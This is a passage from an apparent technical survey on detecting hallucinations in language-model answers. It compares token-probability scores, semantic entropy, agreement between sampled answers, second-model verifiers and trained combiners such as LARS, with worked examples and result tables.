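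Further tests support the choice of adjacent words. Using pairs of tokens instead of pairs of words lowered the mean AUROC from 0.799 to 0.775, and shuffling the order of the tokens lowered it by about 0.04. The type of average hardly mattered for short answers but mattered a lot on RAGTruth, a set of 899 longer responses in which people had marked the hallucinations. Taking the arithmetic mean of each pair gave 0.587 there, while geometric and harmonic means stayed below 0.39. A long text contains many pairs, and one word with very low confidence is enough to pull down a geometric mean, so a single unusual word can again determine the score.

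An AUROC of 0.587 is not much better than guessing, though it beats perplexity (0.473) and the lowest token probability (0.428) on the same responses. On FELM, another set with human labels, Lowest Span Confidence averaged 0.596. Two scores that use the full distribution over the next token did better, with 0.632 and 0.649, so the candidates the model did not choose seem to provide useful information in long answers.

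Other methods pool scores across the candidates at each position and then along the answer. The entropy production rate in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* is the entropy of the leading candidates for each token, averaged over the answer. According to the paper, a single spike of uncertainty can indicate a hallucination even if the rest of the answer is confident. An extended version of the score, which has trained weights, also takes maxima along the answer.

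The Calibrated Entropy Score, from *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), combines the mean and maximum entropy after comparing each with a reference distribution to put them on a common scale. In tests on eight question sets and ten models, it outperformed the other methods that need only one pass and no access to the model's internals. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that generate several answers.

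## Fixed rules that also count agreement between answers

Suppose we ask a model five times for the year of an event, and it answers 1912 (confidence 0.9), 1912 (0.8), 1915 (0.9), 1909 (0.7) and 1912 (0.6). The three highest scores average 0.87, which seems high enough to trust, but at least two of the five answers must be wrong. The average would still be 0.87 if all five answers were 1912, because it depends only on the scores.

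Counting the answers exposes the conflict. Agreement, the share of answers that match the one being judged, is 3/5 or 0.60 for 1912. Weighting each answer by its confidence gives (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3.9 = 2.3/3.9, or about 0.59. The entropy over the three distinct answers, which have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, is

$$H = -0.6\log 0.6 - 2 \times 0.2\log 0.2 \approx 0.95$$

With five answers, the entropy is 0 if they all match and log 5, or 1.61, if they all differ.

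Agreement applies to one answer, so it is 0.60 for 1912 and 0.20 for 1909. Entropy applies to the whole question, so it is 0.95 whichever answer the user sees. If the system shows its first sample, which might well be 1909, entropy won't show that this answer has less agreement than 1912.

These measures all treat consistency as a stand-in for confidence. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) formalised and tested this assumption in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, and found that it held widely across eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and writing database queries. The main weakness of these rules is that the assumption does not hold for every question.

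### Grouping by meaning and semantic entropy

Years are easy to compare, but sentences first have to be grouped by meaning. The usual tool is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that judges whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Bouchard and Chauhan use mutual entailment, grouping two answers together only if each entails the other. "She was born in Toronto" entails "She was born in Canada", but not the reverse, so the two stay in separate groups and the vague answer doesn't count as support for the specific one.

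Comparing answers with a fixed form doesn't require an NLI model. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) treat two multiple-choice replies as equivalent if they select the same option, and two mathematical replies as equivalent if their final results are equal.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is the entropy over these groups. The version without token probabilities uses the share of answers in each group:

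$$SE = -\sum_{C} \frac{n_C}{N} \log \frac{n_C}{N}$$

Here *n*_C is the number of answers in group *C* and *N* is the total. Bouchard and Chauhan convert *SE* into a confidence score between 0 and 1 by computing 1 − *SE*/log *N*, which gives 0.41 for the five years.

The version with token probabilities replaces the share with the total probability of the answers in the group. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, give a general formula that includes this version as a special case. For *M* samples with sequence probabilities *p*_j, it becomes

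$$SE = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \sum_{j \in C(i)} p_j$$

where *C*(*i*) is the group that contains answer *i*. Suppose the samples are "Canberra" at 0.50, "It is Canberra" at 0.10 and "Sydney" at 0.20. The first two share a group with a probability of 0.60, so the entropy is (0.51 + 0.51 + 1.61)/3, or 0.88. Counting alone gives 0.64. As with PRO, duplicate strings can push the total above 1, so an implementation should count each distinct string once.

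Vashurin and colleagues object to this version for two reasons. A model can assign very different probabilities to answers with the same meaning, which makes the sums unreliable. The outer average also describes all the samples, while the user sees only one answer. They measure success with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, they discard the least certain answers step by step, up to half of them, and compare the resulting gain in quality with the gain from a perfect ordering. A random ordering scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On four question-answering sets, semantic entropy had a lower PRR than the plain sequence probability of the greedy answer for all three models tested (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B). The average was 0.41 for semantic entropy and 0.45 for sequence probability.

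In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests with Gemini 1.0 Pro, by contrast, the best agreement score beat the best token-probability score on all six question sets, by 0.01 to 0.07 in F1. F1 combines precision and recall, here in picking out correct answers. The best agreement score was the count-based semantic entropy on four sets and the non-contradiction probability on the other two. The non-contradiction probability averages the NLI model's estimate that a sampled answer does not contradict the original. The comparison slightly favours agreement, because it takes the best of six agreement scores but only the best of two token-probability scores. Together, the two studies give no reason to expect agreement alone to beat a single sequence probability on a new task.

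Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, note that random sampling tends to produce duplicates when answers are short, and that the resulting scores vary considerably between runs. They use beam search to improve such scores. This requires comparing the answers' meanings or using their probabilities instead of counting repeats.

### Weighting the votes by stated confidence

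Xiong and colleagues ran an early comparison of agreement and stated confidence, using GPT-3.5. Measuring agreement among five sampled answers raised the mean AUROC on five question sets from 0.56, for a single stated confidence, to 0.73. Nearly half of the gain came from the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, where the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, it rose only from 0.60 to 0.61. When there are only two possible answers, a model's guesses will often agree by chance.

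Xiong and colleagues then tried to use both signals. Their Avg-Conf rule is the confidence-weighted agreement from the example of the five years:

$$C(y) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{y_i = y\}\, c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i}$$

Here *c*ᵢ is the stated confidence of answer *y*ᵢ, and the indicator is 1 if that answer equals *y* and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, the rule does not reflect the average level of confidence, which cancels out of the fraction. If all five answers are 1912, that answer scores 1 whether each confidence is 0.1 or 0.9. The confidences also have little effect when they are close together. If all five lie between 0.8 and 1, an answer with three of the five votes scores between 0.55 and 0.65.

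Pair-Rank keeps only the order of the model's guesses, on the theory that a model may rank two answers correctly even when its stated percentages are too high. Each response lists several guesses from most to least likely. The rule then looks for the probabilities *P* that best explain all the rankings, by minimising

$$-\sum_{i}\ \sum_{u \succ_i v} \log \frac{P(u)}{P(u) + P(v)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_u P(u) = 1$$

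where *u* ≻ᵢ *v* means that response *i* ranks *u* above *v*. If there are only two answers and 1912 ranks above 1915 in four responses out of five, the solution is 0.8 for 1912 and 0.2 for 1915. With more answers there is usually no such shortcut, and the program has to search for the solution numerically.

Xiong and colleagues compared the rules on GPT-4, using five responses per question. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

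| Rule | Mean AUROC, six sets | AUROC on GSM8K | Mean AUROC, other five sets | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.669 | 0.844 | 0.634 | 0.120 |
| Avg-Conf | 0.669 | 0.410 | 0.721 | 0.115 |
| Pair-Rank | 0.676 | 0.803 | 0.651 | 0.069 |

The paper reports a mean ECE of 0.148 for Avg-Conf, but the six values it lists average 0.115, the figure used here. It recommends Avg-Conf for telling right answers from wrong ones, and Avg-Conf won on five of the six sets. However, more than half of its total lead over agreement on those five came from business ethics questions, and its result on GSM8K was worse than guessing. Pair-Rank's gain in calibration is clearer. These results all come from a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence of how well current models rank their own guesses.

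### Adding or multiplying the two signals

BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller proposed in 2023, is a weighted average of agreement and the model's rating of its own answer. It needs only text, so it works with closed models. As Bouchard and Chauhan describe it, the agreement part *O* is itself a weighted average of an NLI comparison and exact matching:

$$C = \beta\, O + (1-\beta)\, S$$

$$O = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\alpha\,(1 - p_j) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}\{y_j = y\}\Big]$$

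Here *p*_j is the estimated probability that sample *j* contradicts the answer *y*, and *S* is the score of 1, 0.5 or 0 from the text-only self-check described earlier. The NLI part recognises rewordings that exact matching misses, and the exact match limits the damage from NLI errors.

With the rating included, the rule can rank another answer above one that the model repeats but rates incorrect. With β = 0.7, chosen here for illustration, a unanimous answer scores 1.00 if the model rates it correct and 0.70 if it rates it incorrect. An answer with an agreement score of 0.60 and a rating of "correct" scores 0.72, slightly more than the unanimous answer rated incorrect.

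Whether this helps depends on the quality of the rating. When Bouchard and Chauhan tested the components separately on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the non-contradiction score was among the best agreement scores, but the model's rating was generally among the weakest of all the scores. For models of that generation, including the rating probably added more noise than information.

CoCoA, the method of Vashurin and colleagues, multiplies instead. Their aim was to fix the problems they had found in semantic entropy, so the method neither sums the probabilities of different answers nor averages over all pairs of samples. It takes the uncertainty of the answer *y* that the user will see and multiplies it by that answer's average dissimilarity to the *M* samples:

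$$U = u(y) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - g(y, y_i)\big)$$

The first factor *u*(*y*) can be the answer's negative log probability, a length-normalised version of it, or the mean token entropy. A separate language model produces the similarity *g*, a score from 0 to 1 for how close two sentences are in meaning.

Vashurin and colleagues describe multiplying the two scores as a heuristic choice, but in their tests it did better than adding them. One likely reason is that dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, while the negative log probability of a long answer can easily reach 10 or more, so dissimilarity has little effect on the sum. Suppose one answer has a negative log probability of 12 and a dissimilarity of 0.1, and another has 10 and 0.6. Adding gives 12.1 and 10.6, so the first answer looks less certain, but multiplying gives 1.2 and 6.0, so the second does.

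For greedy answers, multiplying the negative log probability by dissimilarity changed the average PRR over the three models as follows:

| Task | Sequence probability alone | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Translation | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Summarisation | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The gain is largest in translation and modest in question answering, which is the task closest to hallucination detection. The question-answering gain does seem robust, since all three versions of CoCoA beat every other method for each of the three models, though the other methods did not include combiners trained on labelled answers. The choice of similarity model also matters. On TriviaQA and CoQA, an NLI-based similarity worked better than the default, and Vashurin and colleagues warn that a general similarity score can miss small differences that decide whether a mathematical answer is right.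 Such a score can presumably also miss the difference between two dates, such as 1912 and 1915.

The NeurIPS 2025 version of *CoCoA* presents the method in terms of minimum Bayes risk decoding, which selects the answer with the lowest expected loss against the other answers a model might give. If the loss is 1 minus the similarity, the formula's second factor estimates that expected loss.

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that CoCoA may need too much computation where speed is critical, but describes it as a strong upper bound on what such after-the-fact methods can achieve. That description seems too generous, because CoCoA gives its lowest possible uncertainty to a false answer that the model always repeats. If every sample has the same meaning as the answer, the second factor is 0 and so is the product, however improbable the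 answer was. In BSDetector's sum, the rating can still lower the score.

### Errors that the model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models make self-consistent errors and how well detectors catch them. They took a model's greedy answer and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error only if all 16 answers had the same meaning, judged by mutual entailment. This definition is strict, but it depends on the temperature, because some of these sets would no longer be unanimous at a higher setting.

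Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. On the science questions of SciQ, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger. If this trend continues beyond the models tested, agreement between answers will become less useful for finding the remaining errors. Tan and colleagues don't establish the cause, but suggest it may be common misconceptions in the training text or biases from supervised training.

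They then tested detectors separately on the two kinds of error, each time against the same number of correct answers. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over four models and two question sets. The probe is a small neural network trained on the model's internal activations. Its training and test questions here come from the same set.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
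|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained probe | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained detectors on inconsistent errors and the worst on self-consistent ones. The second result follows partly from how self-consistent errors are defined. If the 16 answers form a single group, the count-based entropy is 0, the lowest possible score, so the error can at best tie with a correct answer. The AUROC therefore could not exceed 0.5 if the same samples were used for both the definition and the score. Two of the eight measured values were slightly above 0.5, so the two calculations must have differed in some way.

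The fall in the other rows is more informative because it doesn't follow from the definition. Token probability did little better than chance, so PRO and other rules that pool only probabilities are unlikely to solve the problem. P(True), the self-check from the first section, kept more of its accuracy. That supports BSDetector's idea of adding a rating, at least for models whose self-checks work reasonably well and whose interface returns the probability of "True". A score of 0.66 still leaves many repeated errors undetected, and the trained probe needs labels and access to the model's internals.

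### Bringing in a second model

A second model may not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure may overstate the models' independence, since Llama3.1-70B is five times larger and would probably get more of the questions right anyway. Tan and colleagues also ran the first model's answers through the second model and trained another probe on the second model's activations. Combining the two probes raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86.

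In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) reach a similar idea using only text. They first estimated how much better a rule based on one model's answers could get by training a neural network to predict hallucinations from a table of NLI entailment scores for every pair of sampled answers. The best existing rules performed nearly as well as the network, which suggests that refining the agreement formula further would help little. The network gives only an estimate of the best possible performance, and that estimate doesn't apply to rules that add other information, such as token probabilities.

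Their simplest rule with two models is a weighted average of two disagreement scores:

$$(1-\lambda)\, D_{\text{self}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{cross}}$$

*D*_self is 1 minus the mean entailment among the first model's answers, and *D*_cross is 1 minus the mean entailment between those answers and the answers of a second model, the verifier. The combined score is an average of the two, weighted by λ. If the first model always answers 1912 and the verifier always answers 1915, *D*_self is 0 but *D*_cross is 1, so the combined score with λ = 0.5 is 0.5. With a suitable λ, this average performed nearly as well as a neural network trained on both kinds of comparison.

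Calling a large verifier for every question is expensive, so Xue and colleagues also propose a two-stage version:

1. The program samples ten answers from the first model and computes *D*_self.
2. It accepts the answer if *D*_self is below a lower threshold and flags it if *D*_self is above an upper one.
3. For the questions in between, it samples ten answers from the verifier and flags the answer if *D*_cross reaches a third threshold.

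They tested this on 20 pairings of five open models and three question sets, using 400 labelled questions to choose the thresholds and 400 to test. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, the largest average gain in AUROC was 0.10 on SQuAD, 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. These gains are large compared with the differences between formulas that use one model's answers.

The method saves fewer verifier calls than its design suggests. Keeping 95% of the gain required the verifier for 86.5%, 78.5% and 72% of the questions respectively, and keeping 70% of the gain still required it for 40% to 49%. Xue and colleagues estimate the extra computation as the share of questions sent to the verifier times the ratio of the two models' sizes. A 70-billion-parameter verifier for a 7-billion-parameter model adds about ten times the original computation if it checks every question, and nearly eight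 times if it checks 78.5% of them. With that much extra computation, it may make more sense to let the larger model answer the questions. Weaker verifiers also helped in some cases, but the benefit peaked at an intermediate number of calls and then fell.

The two-stage rule also misses self-consistent errors. These have a *D*_self close to 0, so the first stage accepts them without sending the question to the verifier. Setting the lower threshold to 0 would close this gap, because only the most scattered answers would then skip the check. This setting is probably a good starting point when self-consistent errors are the main concern.

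Till and colleagues pool the answers of several models from the start. They divide a fixed number of samples, usually 40, equally among the models and group all the answers by meaning. They then return the answer with the most votes and use the entropy over the groups as the warning score. If one model gives 1912 in all 20 of its samples and another gives 1915 in all 20, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69, although each model alone would score 0.

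The tests covered many teams drawn from 15 models, on 11 sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. The strictest comparison is against the team member that performs best alone, given all 40 samples. The table shows the relative change in AUROC against that model and against the median team member.

| Teams | Change against best member | Teams that beat best member | Change against median member |
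|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and evenly matched | +1.8% | 92% | +5.6% |
| Evenly matched | +0.9% | 68% | +5.4% |
| Random | −4.0% | 8% | +1.3% |

For a model with an AUROC of 0.75, a gain of 1.8% is only about 0.014. The comparison with the median member is more relevant when nobody knows in advance which model suits the task. Each AUROC was also calculated on the answers that the team or model itself selected, so the scores are not all based on the same answers. Random teams did badly because weaker models often disagree with correct answers, which raises the entropy. Near-unanimous agreement was still more trustworthy in these teams than in a single model, so they can help pick out a small group of very reliable answers.

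A team can cost less than drawing 40 samples from its best member, because some of the samples come from cheaper models, but it still costs far more than generating one answer. Majority voting can make results worse on specialised topics, where a single model that has learned the right answer may be outvoted by several that learned the same falsehood from their training data. Till and colleagues suggest weighting the votes by each model's strength or confidence, but did not test this. They also cite evidence that models make more similar mistakes as they get stronger. Among their 15 models, stronger teams gained more from pooling, but the largest model with a published size had 141 billion parameters, and the result may not carry over to the most capable models in use now.

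## Training a rule to combine the scores

Many of the rules so far require a person to choose each score's weight, such as β in BSDetector and λ in the two-model average. Trying a few values works well enough with two scores but quickly becomes impractical with ten. A learned rule instead gets its weights from answers already labeled right or wrong.

### The training procedure

The steps are much the same for every learned rule:

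1. A program puts questions with known answers to the model and saves each answer with all its scores.
2. A grader labels each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The program lists the scores of each answer in a fixed order, such as agreement, top-3 mean, lowest token probability and self-check. This list is the answer's feature vector.
4. A fitting procedure adjusts the weights of a classifier, which turns each vector into an estimated probability that the answer is correct.
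5. The program computes the AUROC on questions that the fitting never used.

The fitting usually minimises the cross-entropy loss over the *N* labelled answers:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[k_i \log q_i + (1-k_i)\log(1-q_i)\Big]$$

Here *k*ᵢ is the label of answer *i* and *q*ᵢ is the classifier's estimate. With an estimate of 0.9, a correct answer adds 0.11 to the sum and a wrong one adds 2.30, so the sum penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Researchers judge the result by AUROC, but AUROC is hard to use as the fitting target because a slight change in the weights usually leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. The fitting procedure then has no basis for choosing which way to adjust the weights.

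Grading by hand is slow, so researchers often use another model to grade answers. Yaldiz and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare each answer with the reference answer, and 96% of its labels matched those of a human evaluator. A few random mistakes do little harm, but systematic ones are worse because the classifier learns them. For example, if the grader tends to mark correct long answers as wrong, the classifier will score long answers too low.

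All answers to the same question should go into the same set, either training or test. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled six answers to each of about 13,000 questions per dataset, which left roughly 60,000 distinct question–answer pairs. If the answers to a question were divided between the two sets, the classifier could score well by memorizing the question.

Any further choices need a third group of questions, the validation set. Seo and colleagues used 1,075 validation questions from Mintaka to choose which layer of the language model to read, and kept 2,152 others for the test. When there are fewer labels, cross-validation makes better use of them. Bouchard and Chauhan split each benchmark's 1,000 questions into five parts, tuned on four and tested on the fifth, repeated this until each part had been the test set once, and averaged the results.

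### Fixed rules as special cases

A learned rule can contain the fixed rules as special cases. Suppose the scores are in descending order, *s*₁ ≥ *s*₂ ≥ … ≥ *s*_K, and the rule is a weighted sum:

$$F = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j s_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j = 1$$

Rules of this form are ordered weighted averages. Each weight belongs to a rank, so *w*₁ always multiplies the highest score, whichever candidate has it. Setting the first *n* weights to 1/*n* and the rest to 0 gives the top-*n* mean, which is the maximum when *n* = 1. The table shows five such rules applied to the sorted scores from the example of the five years (0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6).

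| Rule | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.90 |
| Top-3 mean | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | 0.87 |
| Median | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 0.78 |
| Minimum | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.60 |

Training can also produce weights between these. The top-3 mean is 0.32 for both a clear favourite (0.90, 0.03, 0.03) and a three-way tie (0.32, 0.32, 0.32). Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.47 for the favourite and 0.32 for the tie, so weighting the higher ranks somewhat more is enough to separate them.

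Logistic regression, the simplest common classifier, extends this family. It adds a constant *b* to a weighted sum of its inputs and converts the total to a probability with the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Take a top-*n* mean *m* with threshold *t*, give each of the first *n* scores a weight of *c*/*n* for some positive *c*, and set *b* to −*ct*. The classifier's estimate is then

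$$q = \sigma\big(c\,(m - t)\big)$$

which reaches 0.5 exactly when *m* reaches *t*. Logistic regression on sorted scores can therefore reproduce the entire rule that Seo and colleagues found by grid search, including its threshold.

Some fixed rules are not ordered weighted averages. The gap between the top two scores uses weights of 1 and −1, which logistic regression allows but an average does not. Entropy cannot be written as a weighted sum of the sorted scores. Agreement cannot either, because it depends on the content of the answers, so it has to be a separate input to the classifier.

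### Whether a network learns to pool

Seo and colleagues claim that a neural network trained on confidence scores imitates the top-*n* mean. They say the first layer's weights determine how many candidates count, and the second layer determines the operation, such as taking the mean or the maximum.

Their own network takes two inputs: the 30 highest probabilities for the first token of the answer, and a hidden state, which is the list of activations at one layer of the language model. For LLaMA-3-8B, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the combined input has 4,126. This input passes through a layer of 100 units and then a layer of 30 to a single output. Each unit in those two layers computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with 0 (ReLU). Training makes 20 passes through the training data and leaves the language model unchanged.

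The account is correct that such a network can reproduce fixed rules. The top 30 probabilities are presumably sorted in descending order, so one unit in the first layer can compute any ordered weighted average of them. For example, one unit could compute the mean of the top 15 and another the maximum.

However, the division of labour between the layers does not follow. With sorted scores, the first layer can determine both the number of candidates and the operation, so the second layer only has to combine the results. With unsorted scores, the network would need its later layers to find a maximum, for example through the identity max(*a*, *b*) = *b* + ReLU(*a* − *b*). But then the first layer could not select the top *n*, because each weight would apply to a fixed slot instead of a rank.

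Seo and colleagues did not test whether training finds pooling weights. They do not report training a network on the probabilities alone or inspecting the fitted weights. The combined network's design gives the probabilities a small part, since only 3,000 of its about 416,000 parameters connect to them. The Mintaka training set has 7,583 labels for fitting all of these parameters. Adding the probabilities to the hidden state raised the AUROC on Mintaka only from 0.77 to 0.79.

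Scale is another obstacle, because a candidate with a probability of 0.001 needs a weight a thousand times larger than a candidate with a probability of 1 to have the same effect on the sum. A network that starts with small random weights will probably make little use of the lower ranks unless someone rescales the inputs or takes their logarithms. One could test the account directly by training the same layers on the 30 probabilities alone and checking whether any unit has roughly equal weights up to some rank and weights near zero after it.

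An experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues comes closest to this test. They trained a small network with two hidden layers only on each answer's token probabilities. With Llama2-7b on TriviaQA, it reached an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.697 for the length-normalised probability. TokenSAR and MARS, two hand-written formulas that weight tokens by their contribution to the answer's meaning, did better, at 0.747 and 0.751. The result is only indirect evidence about the top-*n* mean, because the inputs were successive tokens of one answer, not competing candidates for one position. But it suggests that training adds little when the classifier's only input is one answer's token probabilities.

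### What each classifier can express

The example of the five years shows how a classifier can weigh two kinds of score. The answer 1912 had an agreement of 0.60, and the three highest confidence scores averaged 0.867. A plain average of these two numbers is 0.73. Suppose training had produced a constant of −4, a weight of 5 for agreement and a weight of 1 for the top-3 mean (the figures are invented). Then

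$$z = -4 + 5 \times 0.60 + 1 \times 0.867 = -0.133, \qquad q = \sigma(-0.133) \approx 0.47$$

According to the classifier, the answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If all five answers had been 1912, with the same confidence scores, *z* would be 1.867 and the estimate 0.87. For 1909, with an agreement of 0.20, the estimate is 0.11, while the plain average is still 0.53. Because the weight on agreement is 5, each extra 0.1 of agreement adds 0.5 to *z* and multiplies the estimated odds of a correct answer by about 1.65.

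A weighted average with the same 5-to-1 ratio gives 1912 a score of 0.64. Because *z* is six times this average minus 4, the average ranks answers in the same order as the logistic classifier and has the same AUROC. Logistic regression also gives an estimate on a probability scale, and it can assign a negative weight to a score that tends to be higher for wrong answers.

Neither rule can make the importance of one score depend on another. A lowest token probability of 0.2 is a bad sign in a three-token answer but fairly normal in a hundred-token answer. Logistic regression can take length as an extra input, but length then shifts *z* by the same amount whether the lowest probability is 0.2 or 0.9. To get around this, someone has to add the product of length and lowest probability as another input.

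Decision trees handle such cases directly because they are a series of yes/no tests. A tree can first check whether the answer has more than 20 tokens, then apply a different cutoff to the lowest probability on each branch. A single tree is unstable, so the two usual methods combine many trees.

| Classifier | How it combines scores | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 | A fixed rate of exchange between scores |
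| Logistic regression | Any weights plus a constant, converted to a probability | A fixed rate of exchange, including scores that count against an answer |
| Random forest | Averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the answers | Cutoffs, and scores whose importance depends on other scores |
| Boosted trees | Adds small trees one at a time, each correcting the remaining errors | Cutoffs and dependencies, often more sharply than a forest, with more risk of fitting noise |

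Trees are more flexible than a weighted average, so they can fit chance patterns in the training set. If the set happens to contain three wrong answers with an agreement between 0.80 and 0.85, a tree may learn that 0.82 is worse than 0.75. This cannot happen with a weighted average, because raising any score never lowers the result. More flexible classifiers generally need more labels before their advantages outweigh such errors.

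### A tuned weighted average

Bouchard and Chauhan chose the simplest of these forms, a weighted average. They convert each score to a scale from 0 to 1 and use non-negative weights that sum to 1. The scores can come from agreement, token probabilities or a model's rating of the answer, and users can add others. A general-purpose search program tries different weights on graded answers, so it can optimise targets that, unlike cross-entropy, do not change smoothly with the weights. It either finds the weights with the best AUROC and then chooses a threshold, or chooses weights and threshold together to maximise F1.

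The table compares the second version's F1 on answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro with that of the best single score of any kind on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best single score | Tuned weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense, multiple choice) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC (school science, multiple choice) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| PopQA (facts about named entities) | 0.53 | 0.49 |
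| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The weighted average scores higher than the best single score on one benchmark, ties with it on two and scores lower on three. Its mean is 0.718, compared with 0.722 for the best single scores. Bouchard and Chauhan say that the combination typically surpasses its components, which is true of most components but not of the best one. The comparison slightly favors the single scores, because the best one is known only after the test and was not the same on every benchmark. Someone choosing a score in advance might well have picked a worse one. On this evidence, the weighted average mainly protects against a bad choice.

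The combination could give a weight of 1 to the best score and 0 to the others, so a thorough search would never do worse than the best single score on the answers used for tuning. The losses must therefore come from an incomplete search or from weights that suited the tuning answers better than the test answers. F1 makes the second problem more likely because it jumps whenever an answer crosses the threshold, so a search can easily settle on weights that raise it by chance.

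Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression and mention in a footnote that most of its component scores outperformed it. Logistic regression can produce any ranking that a weighted average can, so the form of the classifier cannot explain this result. The threshold may be the cause. Gemini answered only 28% of the NQ-Open questions correctly, so a logistic classifier there would seldom estimate a probability of correctness above 0.5, and a default cutoff of 0.5 would label nearly every answer incorrect. Another possible cause is that several of the agreement scores are near duplicates, which can lead to large positive and negative weights that cancel on the training answers but not on other answers. Because the footnote gives no figures, it is weak evidence against logistic regression in general.

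### LARS, a scorer that also reads the answer

Yaldiz and colleagues went much further than choosing weights. They argue that a formula based on probabilities alone misses too much. Their example is the reply "The tallest building in the world might be Burj Khalifa with its lovely sight." The model may give high probabilities to both "might" and "Burj Khalifa", so any product or average of them is high, even though "might" expresses doubt. The words "with its lovely sight" also affect the average, although they are irrelevant to whether the answer is correct.

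The scorer, LARS (Learnable Response Scoring), is itself a language model. It starts from RoBERTa-base, a text encoder with 125 million parameters, and adds a final layer that outputs one number. The input is the question followed by the answer, with a special token after each answer token to represent its probability. Training uses cross-entropy on labelled answers, as in the general procedure.

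RoBERTa represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, and a single probability would be hard to detect among them. LARS therefore divides the range from 0 to 1 into eight intervals, each containing about the same number of the probabilities in the training data, and gives each interval its own block of 96 positions in the vector. The special token for a probability in the third interval, for instance, has the same positive value throughout the third block and 0 everywhere else. This loses the exact probability but makes different levels of confidence easy to tell apart. With more intervals, the scorer could fit small, meaningless fluctuations.

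With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, LARS reached an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.748 for the length-normalised probability and 0.799 for the better of the two formulas that weight tokens by meaning. Averaged over five models, LARS reached 0.846 and the length-normalised probability 0.690. LARS had a smaller lead over the best agreement-based score, which reached 0.853 for Llama 3 8B. That score needs no labels, but it requires five sampled answers, while LARS needs one.

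LARS benefits from both the text and the probabilities in its input. With Llama2-7b on TriviaQA, it scored 0.851, compared with 0.750 for a version given only the text and 0.721 for the small network given only the probabilities. Removing the question but keeping the answer and its probabilities lowered the score by only 0.019. The text-only version beat the length-normalised probability without access to the model's confidence, so part of what LARS learns is evidently which kinds of question and answer are prone to error.

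The form in which a network receives the text also affects its score. Yaldiz and colleagues trained another network on the probabilities plus a single vector summarizing the question and answer. It scored 0.666, while the network given only the probabilities scored 0.721. Adding information can therefore make a classifier worse if the information is in an unsuitable form and the extra inputs mostly give the classifier more ways to fit noise.

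Sampling several answers adds little when LARS scores them. For Llama 3 8B, semantic entropy over five answers raises the AUROC from 0.748 to 0.835 with length-normalised probabilities. With LARS scores it reaches 0.866, no better than the 0.872 from a single answer. The other models vary slightly, and the average over all five models is 0.851 with semantic entropy and 0.846 without it. SentSAR, another way of pooling the same answers, reached 0.879 for Llama 3 8B, but a gain of 0.007 is hard to justify when it requires generating five times as many answers.

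#### Labels and transfer

With as few as 1,000 labelled questions, LARS beat the hand-written formulas for scoring a single answer, and it kept improving as the number grew. Labelling one dataset for one model took about 30 hours of GPU time, and the training took about 4.

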